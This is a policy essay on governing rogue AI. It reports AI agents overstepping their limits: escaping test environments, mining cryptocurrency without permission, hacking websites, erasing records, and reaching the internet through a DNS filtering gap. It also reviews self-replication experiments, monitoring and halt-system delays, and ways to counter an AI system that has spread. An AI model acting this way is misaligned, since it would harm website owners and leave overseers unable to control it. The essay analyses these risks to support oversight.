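AISI has tracked self-replication with RepliBench, a benchmark built by Black, Stickland and colleagues. Its 86 tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, copying them to another machine, and staying there. From their first tests, they concluded that five frontier models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the steps involved and were improving quickly.

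On 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves to a machine and staying there. This is a problem for a registry, which would try to stop an unregistered system from obtaining money and computing power. But the tasks were simplified, and AISI thought success in real conditions was still unlikely.

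Palisade tested whether AI models could both break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working AI model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. About a year earlier, the figures for the two companies' models were 6% and 0%, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

Those percentages overstate self-replication, because the Claude and GPT models were installing one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Their own weights are not public, so they had no copy to install. Two Qwen models did copy themselves, the larger in 19% of attempts and the smaller in 33%. Jeff Watkins, a consultant, told Live Science that the experiment was a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks, and that he worried more about criminals using such agents than about models spreading by themselves.

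In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a model could spread through cheap household devices. They tested the parts separately:

- A model with 9 billion weights managed to get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.
- A model with 26 billion weights ran across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.
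- In a simulated network of eight devices, only one open-weight model completed the full copying cycle. This was GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which reached all eight devices in four of five trials.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, replied that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The researchers had told the models to spread, and the target devices did not require a password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the experiment was also limited because the model in charge of the copying ran on a separate server. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that their result is an upper bound on real-world success.

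Kurtzer's criticism is fair given what anyone has demonstrated so far. But GLM-5.2 is already public, and nobody can recall it if someone later builds a working version of the attack.

The incidents outside planned experiments were different. In December 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside researchers found further attacks that nobody had disclosed, including some on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*).

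Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, then looked at activity between March and 20 September. It found that OpenAI agents had taken data from 55 websites, including those for the FBI's crime statistics and the Mayo Clinic (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). Most of the data was public, but the company also found attempts to create accounts and evidence that agents had tried to erase records.

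These agents gained access they should not have had, and in some cases outsiders did not work out what had happened until months later. The evidence for self-replication, by contrast, comes from experiments in which people told the models to copy themselves.

### What a copy needs to run

A copied model can't run without suitable hardware, and the largest models need a lot of it. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, 5 trillion weights would take up 10 terabytes and take more than two hours to send over the 10-gigabit link. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 125 chips. Those chips would cost about $3.9 million at 2025 prices and, with servers and cooling, draw roughly 175 kilowatts. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost $6,000 a day.

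Each of these leaves a trace. A cloud company would notice if a customer stopped paying, and the owner of a hacked data centre would probably notice that 125 chips were busy. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. A frontier model could therefore send its weights to thousands of servers but be able to run on only a few of them.

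A one-terabyte model is a harder case because it fits on 13 H100s, fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. That limit would do little to stop somebody from running a finished model. Developers can also halve the number of chips needed by storing each weight in one byte instead of two, usually with a modest loss of quality.

The smallest models leave the fewest traces and have no central machine to switch off, but they would spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one device would become about 1,000 after a month and a million after two, provided enough devices were vulnerable. An agency would have time to respond if it could act within a week, but not if it waited ten months for evidence.

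For now, the models that could spread most easily are much less capable than those that need a data centre. An agency could reasonably concentrate on large data centres while that remains true, but it would have to keep testing small models to know when the gap narrows.

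## What could be done about an AI system already out of control in many countries?

If copies of an AI system were running in dozens of countries and no person or organisation controlled them, many governments and companies would have to act at almost the same time. Nobody has faced such a case. The best evidence on how to respond comes from the American research organisation RAND, which ran an exercise for officials and separately examined the most drastic technical options. OpenAI also has some practical experience of stopping models on its own machines.

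### Working out who is responsible

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

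In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The players must advise the president without knowing who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have established that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

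The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war, and would have moved quickly to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and China's immediate help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong initial guess about the attacker might rule out the right response later.

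A few measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Four runs with American players cannot show how likely such an attack is or how China would react to one. The exercise also made the players' task easier by giving them the answer after a week. Outside investigators needed months to work out some of what OpenAI's agents had done in 2026. Even a week's delay matters if the system is spreading. If the number of copies doubled every three days, there would be about five times as many by the second turn, a week later (2^(7/3) ≈ 5).

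Players in all four runs wanted the government to be able to trace AI-enabled attacks faster. But if only American investigators had traced an attack to a rogue AI, and Washington asked Beijing to disconnect several data centres, Chinese officials could not tell whether the request was honest or an attempt to weaken their networks before an American attack. Americans would have the same doubt about a Chinese request. If technicians from both countries had examined the same captured copy of the AI, neither government would have to rely on the other's word.

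An international agency could host such a team. It would need access to infected machines, methods that governments had agreed on beforehand, and a way to compare a captured copy with developers' models. The comparison might identify the model, but investigators would need logs, payment records and witnesses to find out who had started it and whether they had meant to cause harm.

The agency should report what the system is and where it is running before it tries to assign blame. Governments could start to contain the system with only those facts. They would find it much harder to agree on a culprit, as the dispute over chemical attacks in Syria showed.

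### Measures to try first

Most of the early measures are ones that companies and governments already use against criminals. Each would deprive the system of something it needs but has an obvious gap.

| Measure | Who would carry it out | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share alerts about the system's files, network addresses and methods | Companies and national cybersecurity agencies | Everything, unless the recipients act |
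| Patch the security flaws it uses | Software makers and device owners | Copies already running, and devices that no longer get updates |
| Close its cloud accounts | Cloud companies | Copies on hacked machines |
| Freeze its payments | Banks and payment companies | A system that steals its computing power |
| Refuse to sell it chips, or disconnect the ones it uses | Chip sellers and data centre operators | Small models on household devices |
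| Isolate a network or cut its power | Network operators, utilities and governments | Copies elsewhere |

Alerts should go out first, because the other measures depend on them. However, criminals can also learn from a detailed alert about a flaw that many owners have not yet patched. An operator who finds a copy should disconnect the machine, save the copy for investigators and only then wipe the machine. If the operator reconnects it without fixing the flaw, another copy can get in.

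The players in RAND's exercise found that even these steps required information they did not have, such as which systems were most vulnerable and whether anyone could shut down the riskiest ones without shutting down the rest. The government would have to work with the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Players discussed fitting off switches to robots and other connected devices, but some worried about security and civil rights. Several thought the switches would have to be physical, because an attacker who controlled a device could disable a software switch.

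### What a developer can stop

A developer can act fastest while the system still runs on the developer's own machines. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was searching a stored, offline copy of the web for a training task. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, and reached a public chatbot.

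日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The training run still continued for about two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed.

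OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its safety case, the argument that the work was safe enough to do, had depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. The company wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap, and to test the system further by attacking it, before resuming. It also added blocks in two independent layers.

This was OpenAI's second slowdown in two months. In August, it had announced a two-week halt to part of the training of its newest models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the halt to the break-in at Hugging Face in July and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

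OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards the company now uses from training to public release, including a central halt system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks all research jobs in which a model produces output, and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher writing an off switch into a program. If Control Room itself goes down, the models stop too. An agency could require every large developer to follow the same rule, so that an attacker could not keep a model running by disabling its off switch.

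The 35 seconds begin only once somebody decides to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came between the alert and the stop. OpenAI has tried to remove this delay by stopping a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Detection could still be too slow in a worse case, because copying a one-terabyte model over a fast link takes about 13 minutes and the monitors took up to 15 minutes to notice the agent. The September agent had much more limited access, which it used to send questions to a chatbot.

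Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research machines. It does not cover stolen or published copies, or anything an agent has left on a machine it broke into. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service for fetching software components, which they also used to leave messages for one another. OpenAI could shut down its own models but had no such control over Hugging Face's servers.

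The company also decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to restart, and its competitors did not have to pause with it. An agency could run unannounced tests of each developer's halt system and have inspectors confirm any repair before training resumed. It would still need other powers to deal with copies that had already left the developer's computers.

### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could try if an AI system had spread around the world, or soon would, and was about to cause a catastrophe for humanity and the US government. He looks only at technical options with global reach that the United States could conceivably use alone and at short notice. He therefore excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade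 the system.

#### An electromagnetic pulse

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires and could burn out the electronics the AI system runs on. According to 112.ua, the United States caused a powerful pulse of this kind in 1962 when it exploded a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific.

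An electromagnetic pulse is much less certain to destroy a data centre. The field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, so a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts, enough to ruin small components. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to a tenth, leaving 50 volts. Vermeer thinks that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded and that nobody could know the full effect without setting off a real pulse.

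A single explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, the United States would need about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

The pulses might do more damage to power grids than to computers. That could cut off the AI system's electricity, but it would also cripple the people trying to fight it. A system with shielded robots or stored backups might recover before they did. An American president could order the attack, but other nuclear powers would probably see it as a first strike and might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer doubts this option is viable and thinks that if anyone knew where the copies were, cutting power to those places would be better.

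#### A global internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet would be an attempt to stop the system from spreading and its copies from working together. It would not delete any of them. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. However, most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI system might find routes through smaller networks.
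- **Names.** The DNS depends on 13 root servers with 12 operators. Nine operators have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers stopped, stored records would keep many websites reachable for about a day. Software could also use numerical addresses directly.
- **Cables and exchanges.** There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points where networks connect. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain.

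Shutting down the internet to stop an AI system could interrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and military communications. People would also have to find and remove the remaining copies of the system without using the internet to coordinate. No single official could order a full shutdown, because the US government would need control over foreign companies or help from their governments. It could come closest to acting alone by attacking the Domain Name System (DNS), which matches website names to numerical addresses. But the DNS exists mainly because people remember names better than numbers, so losing it might hurt people more than it would hurt the AI system.

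#### AI against AI

The remaining option is to release specialised AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up the computing power it needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He considers such tools more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but highly speculative.

The main difficulty in using a program against a rogue AI is keeping control of it. The program needs a good deal of independence to defeat an opponent that keeps adapting, and that independence could make it a second rogue AI. Its designers could include a kill switch, but the opponent might discover and use it. The defenders would have one important advantage in computing power, because they could run their tools in whole data centres, while the rogue AI would probably have to steal capacity from many scattered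 machines.

A government could release these tools without asking anyone. They would do less damage than a pulse or a shutdown, but they would still break into computers and might interfere with machines in hospitals or factories. Other countries could reasonably treat their release as a cyberattack.

Vermeer suggests that a government might use AI tools first, then limit internet access to stop the system from spreading again, and use the pulse only if everything else failed. One drawback is that a shutdown would also stop the hunter programs from reaching new machines. He concludes that existing tools may not work at all, so preventing such a crisis is essential.

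#### What an agency would add

Vermeer is pessimistic partly because he asks what one country could do alone. He accepts that countries that planned together beforehand could respond quickly and locally, with less damage than a single global action. An agency could help governments prepare by maintaining a network of officials and companies able to disconnect machines in each country, and a way to contact them without the public internet. It could also warn every nuclear power before anyone took a step that might look like an attack.

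International control would create its own problems. Governments might argue while the AI system spread, and the system could read the agency's plans if it had broken into the agency's computers. A central switch for the world's internet would also attract hackers, as well as governments that wanted to silence their opponents. It would be safer for each country to control its own networks and for the agency to coordinate when countries act.

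### What governments would have to agree beforehand

An agency's director could declare an emergency faster than a committee, but few governments would let one foreign official disconnect their networks. They might let the director order minor, reversible steps, such as suspending an account or disconnecting a particular server, if anything that affected a whole network required the country's consent. OpenAI says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop, but emergency rules would also have to bind cloud companies, network operators and banks.

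The agreement would need to define an emergency, possibly by the amount of harm. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI counts an event as a systemic risk if it could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. A rule that required 50 actual deaths would not have applied after the 26 deaths in RAND's scenario. A better definition would rely on early signs, such as copies of the system in more than one country that the people responsible for it cannot stop.

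The evidence required for a shutdown should depend on how its cost compares with the damage it would prevent. Suppose that disconnecting a data centre for a day costs $5 million and would prevent $500 million of damage if the suspicion is correct. Disconnecting it is worthwhile if that chance is above 5 ÷ 500, or 1%. If a wider shutdown would cost $400 billion and prevent $500 billion of damage, the chance has to be above 80%. A single credible alert might therefore justify disconnecting a server, while closing a country's networks should require a captured copy of the AI system that experts from rival countries have examined.

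Emergency orders should expire unless renewed, as in MIRI's draft treaty. Less disruptive measures could last a few days before a review, and a national network shutdown perhaps only hours. Reviewers should check whether the danger has passed, much as OpenAI wanted proof of a repair before it resumed training. Renewal should not require every government to agree, because one veto could then end the measures, as Russia's veto ended the panel on North Korean sanctions.

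Finally, the developer or the person who released the system should pay for the damage if investigators can identify them, but they may be unknown or bankrupt. Companies that disconnect innocent customers also need protection from lawsuits, or they will wait for a court order before acting. Oil companies already contribute to an international fund that compensates victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's payments don't cover the damage. Large AI developers and data centre operators could pay into a similar fund for people harmed by the AI system or by the emergency measures. The fund could later recover what it can from those at fault.

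## Who would hold the agency to account?

An agency that can disconnect a rogue AI could also disconnect a newspaper, an opposition party or a competitor that uses the same data centres. Critics of a Turing Police therefore worry that the agency, or whoever gains influence over it, could misuse this power.

### How the tools could be misused

To enforce the rules, inspectors would need records of what large data centres are doing, and perhaps of what users ask the models running there. A government could use the same records to find out which journalists were investigating it. Officials who can ban research could extend the ban to privacy software, because it hides computations from inspectors as well as from criminals. A government could also ask the agency to shut down a foreign chatbot a week before an election, citing safety reasons that no outsider could check.

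A limit on training would help whoever was ahead when it took effect. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would leave existing models in use but forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that already owned a model above that limit could keep selling it for decades, while no newcomer could legally train one of the same size. The United States and China would have the same advantage over other countries.

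*An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, from the American libertarian think tank the Reason Foundation, attacks the agency that Marcus and Reuel proposed in 2023. The Foundation asks who would represent the "society at large" that was supposed to help guide the agency, and who would choose those representatives. Marcus and Reuel suggested that the agency could consider how to penalise the spread of misinformation. Governments would impose any penalties, but a president who wanted to silence a critic could cite the verdict of a neutral international body. The Foundation adds that the IAEA has a limited, measurable task, whereas people use generative AI for so many purposes that policing its use would mean monitoring the public.

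This is a good argument against giving an agency any say over what AI systems may tell people. It is weaker against an agency that deals only with very large training runs, which few people will ever attempt.

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that strict controls would stay narrow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that rivals can match a frontier model within months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and eventually require a license for each release. The next powerful digital technology would lead to the same demands, so they expect state power over what people may build and publish to expand permanently.

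Kapoor and Narayanan point to encryption as a precedent. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that officials always be able to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and policy changes later ended these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient, for example by fixing flaws in hospital software and screening orders for synthetic biology products.

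Resilience would help against criminals who use AI, but less against a superintelligence. MIRI also objects that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against. Much therefore depends on how dangerous AI becomes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, though this argument weakens as catastrophe becomes more likely.

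### Would a race concentrate power more?

MIRI concedes that governments could misuse its treaty, but argues that a race to build superintelligence would be worse. In a race, a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, would probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, and there might be no way to remove them. MIRI suggests limiting the agency's power by defining its authority narrowly, having several governments share control, and making its work transparent.

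This reply is persuasive if a race would probably produce a superintelligence that a few people could control. If progress levels off, or several companies stay about equally advanced, no small group would gain that much power, and governments would have built a global monitoring system to prevent a takeover that would not have happened anyway. MIRI also points out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. That makes the treaty less novel, but it will do little to reassure people who object to those powers too.

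*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives both sides some support. Its 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for dangerous AI capabilities and also for the centralisation of power, even with practical safeguards. They attributed the second risk partly to commercial and political power reinforcing each other, a cycle that an agency could break or become part of. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread control of AI is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on whether people can challenge decisions and hold those in charge to account.

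### Bostrom's case for global policing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader argument for strong policing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at controlling individuals and states. Suppose somebody discovers how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to use it and did not fear punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and 4,000 would remain even if half of them were persuaded not to.

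Bostrom concludes that governments would have to stop every attempt in advance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors for suspicious activity and alerts human officers. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. Strong global governance would also be needed to make every country police its citizens and to stop states from using such weapons themselves.

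He warns that surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion, and that a captured world government might end political progress for good. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers. He says the hypothesis supports such measures roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be true. According to The Next Web (2019), he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

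Tracking data centre chips would be far less intrusive than the cameras around people's necks in Bostrom's system. But if better training methods made it possible to train dangerous models on home computers, enforcing the same limits would require something closer to that system. MIRI wants to restrict research partly to avoid reaching that point.

Critics have questioned several steps in the argument. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* says that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that continued technological development is not inevitable. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković suggests that repression could create the attackers it is meant to stop. Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković proposes mapping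 possible technologies in advance to identify the dangerous ones, and working against totalitarianism. A novel is weak evidence for how people become terrorists, but it is reasonable to count new enemies among the risks of surveillance.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who would decide what humanity needs protection from. They fear that a "global security elite" would act within the existing hierarchy of states and present the interests of the most powerful as everyone's interests. A council of two governments that could order inspections everywhere else would be open to this criticism even if catastrophe were very likely, because the danger alone would not justify putting those two governments in charge.

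Whether an agency is worth having depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is without one. Suppose an agency would halve that risk but add a 2% risk of lasting global tyranny, and that both outcomes are equally bad. The agency is then worth having only if the original risk is above 4%. If the original risk is 10%, a figure MIRI says many experts accept for human extinction, the agency prevents five percentage points of risk and adds two. If it is 1%, the agency prevents half a point and still adds two. MIRI would dispute the added 2%, because it expects the AI race to make tyranny more likely.

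### Who might capture the agency?

Even a well-designed agency could come to serve the companies it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that an industry has more money and a stronger interest in influencing rules than the general public. The problem is worse in AI because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who get most of their information from those firms can come to serve them without being bribed.

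Other industries could also put pressure on the agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the groups whose interests AI threatens. They could ask for limits on AI in the name of safety while mainly wanting protection from competition.

One remedy is to separate the people who test models from those who make and enforce the rules. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says that national safety institutes can work more easily with companies if other agencies regulate them. But the regulators may then lack the technical knowledge to write good rules.

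The agency would find it harder to stay independent of powerful states, because it would need their money, intelligence and cooperation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2026) recommends transparent procedures to prevent technologically advanced countries from dominating, and cites the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. But clear procedures are little help if a powerful member can stop cases from being heard. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which lost the ability to hear new cases in December 2019.

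### Secrets, staff and AI tools

Governments have reason to worry that inspections would leak their secrets. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An AI inspector could learn what a military data centre was for without copying any files.

The agency could require inspectors to work on computers that never leave the site, and use automated checks that report only whether a facility has followed the rules. These measures reduce leaks but make mistakes harder to find. If a check reports a violation without revealing the data behind it, other governments have to trust the result, and the accused company may not know what to dispute.

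Finding good inspectors would be difficult too. Few people understand frontier AI research well enough, and companies can pay them far more than most public bodies can. Hiring 200 of them at €1 million each would cost €200 million a year, more than the IAEA spends on all its inspections. Governments could let the agency pay more than other international bodies do and let it charge developers a fee to cover the cost. But an agency funded by fees would lose income whenever it shut down a developer.

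The agency could also borrow engineers from companies. They would arrive with up-to-date knowledge, but might hesitate to punish a firm that could employ them again. A rule against returning to the industry for several years would reduce this conflict of interest, but would also deter many of the best candidates.

Inspectors would probably use AI to search code, logs and chip records that no human team could read. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares this to police who need cars to catch criminals in cars. It warns that one company might become so much more advanced than its rivals that only its own AI could check its systems. If the company had secretly trained that AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the AI might overlook the company's violations when the agency used it for inspections.

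The agency could run models from several developers on its own computers and compare their results. If three models each miss 10% of violations independently, all three will miss only 0.1%. But developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so the models may share a weakness. If all three miss the same violations, the agency still misses 10%. It could also come to depend on older models that cannot detect the newest ways of hiding a training run. People would therefore need to check a sample of the results, including cases where the models found no violation.

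### Rules that change too slowly, or spread too far

If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, a limit that takes two years to revise will be too high by a factor of nine. Officials could change limits immediately and ask members to confirm the change later, as MIRI's treaty would allow in urgent cases. However, a developer could then be breaking a rule that did not exist when its training run began. The agency should be able to halt such a run, but it would be unfair to punish the developer for starting it.

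Powers to act quickly also make it easier for an agency to take on new tasks. Hobson and Corry explain that this is likely when the aim is to prevent risks, because a threat usually involves an identifiable source of harm, while a risk is a set of conditions that might one day lead to harm. An agency created to stop particular training runs could gradually extend its work to the research, people and publications that might make such a run possible.

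Legislators can sometimes narrow a broad rule before it takes effect. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions on the internet. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the final law applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that universities and research funders be able to veto military uses of AI research. The proposal would limit this power by defining in advance what could trigger a veto, requiring a group to make the decision, and allowing appeals. A treaty could place similar limits on the agency. The paper acknowledges that hostile interests might still capture the veto process.

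An AI treaty could let officials change a compute limit but require governments to ratify any new purpose, such as controlling misinformation. It would be hard to decide how broadly to define the original purpose. "Preventing loss of control" could justify almost anything, while "limiting large training runs" could leave the agency powerless if somebody invented a dangerous kind of AI that needed few chips.

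### The Kadi case

People also need a way to challenge the agency when it makes a mistake. In October 2001, a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. Every UN member had to freeze his money, and the European Union did so through a regulation. The EU showed him none of the evidence and gave him no chance to answer it.

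Kadi sued, but a lower EU court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review the regulation, because EU countries must obey the Security Council. The EU's highest court disagreed in September 2008 and struck the regulation down. *The Court annuls the Council regulation* (Court of Justice of the European Communities, 2008) explains that the judges were reviewing the EU's own law, not the UN resolution behind it. They held that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective review by a court and to property.

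The judges accepted that a freeze has to come as a surprise, since a warning would give the person time to move the money. But the authorities must give their reasons as soon as possible afterwards. The court also kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

The EU then gave Kadi a summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list. He sued again and won a final judgment in July 2013. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013) sets out how EU courts should handle such cases:

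- The authorities have to prove their allegations. The accused person does not have to disprove them.
- The authorities cannot use secrecy as a reason to withhold evidence from the judges. If they refuse to provide it, the court decides the case without it.
- Judges can keep evidence from the accused if there is a good security reason. They may provide a summary instead, and must consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the accused could not respond to it.

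Most of the reasons given for sanctioning Kadi were detailed enough for him to answer, but the authorities had produced no evidence to support them. The UN had already removed its restrictions in 2012, according to FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013), about 11 years after it imposed them.

*European Commission Et Al. V. Kadi (E.C.J.)* (2017) argues that Kadi's victory opened a major gap in the international sanctions system. A similar ruling could stop EU countries from carrying out an AI agency's orders, leaving data centres there beyond its reach. So even governments that care mainly about effective enforcement have a reason to give the accused a fair procedure.

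### Giving the accused a hearing

Suppose the agency suspects that a company in Rotterdam is training a banned model. Dutch authorities could switch off the company's chips without warning, because a warning might give staff time to copy the weights. Within a few days of the shutdown, the agency should tell the company which site and dates it suspects and how large it thinks the training run was. The company could respond with logs and electricity records. If the agency's evidence came from a spy, independent judges would need to see it even if the company could not.

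The agency would have to prove that the run exceeded the limit. Judges who followed the Kadi rulings might also reject the presumption about intent in the If Anyone Builds It draft, because it would require the company to prove that it was not trying to build superintelligence.

A researcher might find it harder to mount a defence, because no instrument can show whether an idea counts as banned research, whereas electricity records can help to show how large a training run was. The researcher would need published rules, a written explanation of the decision and a hearing before experts who had not taken part in it.

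The UN has created a partial remedy for people on the list that once included Kadi. Since 2009, an independent Ombudsperson has reviewed requests for removal and made recommendations to the Security Council committee. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024), the committee had granted 71 of the 102 requests that had gone through the full process. The review therefore often changes the outcome, but this doesn't necessarily mean that 70% of the original listings were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to apply, and the Ombudsperson considers only whether a listing is justified now.

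An AI agency would need a faster and more independent appeals system than the UN Ombudsperson's. One man's request took 14 months, from June 2023 to August 2024. In two recently completed cases, seven governments did not answer the Ombudsperson's requests for information. The office still lacked full independence from the UN's administration, and a shortage of cash was delaying translations and interviews. Under a licensing system, a company that waited 14 months to win its appeal could find that its rivals now needed less than a third of the computing power to get the same result, so winning would be worth little without compensation.

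### Immunity and review

A company that lost a year's business through the agency's mistake might be unable to sue it. National courts generally cannot hear cases against international organisations such as the UN, because member states grant them immunity. This immunity is meant to stop one country from using its courts to control an organisation that belongs to many. Without it, a government could ask a friendly judge to block every inspection of its data centres.

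This protection can leave victims without a remedy. Relatives of people killed by Bosnian Serb forces at Srebrenica in 1995 sued the UN in the Netherlands. The Dutch Supreme Court had to decide whether the UN was immune even though the relatives had no other remedy and the case concerned genocide, and it upheld the immunity (*Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and ors v Netherlands and United Nations*, 2012). In June 2013, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that this did not violate the relatives' right to go to court (Cogan, 2013, *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica v. Netherlands*).

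An AI treaty could give the agency immunity in national courts but create a special tribunal to hear complaints against it. Judges could serve a single long term, so they would not have to please governments to be reappointed. They would need the power to see secret evidence, suspend an order within days and award compensation from a fund that member states had paid into in advance. An independent auditor could also examine the agency's work as a whole, because people cannot complain about inspectors reading their messages if they do not know it happened.

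The tribunal would still depend on governments to appoint its judges, fund it and obey its decisions. National courts could be a second check, as in the Kadi case, but only if a national authority carried out the agency's order. If the agency could switch off chips remotely by itself, there might be no national decision for a court to review. The treaty could preserve this check by requiring the host country to confirm each remote shutdown within a few days, though an uncooperative government could then switch the chips back on.

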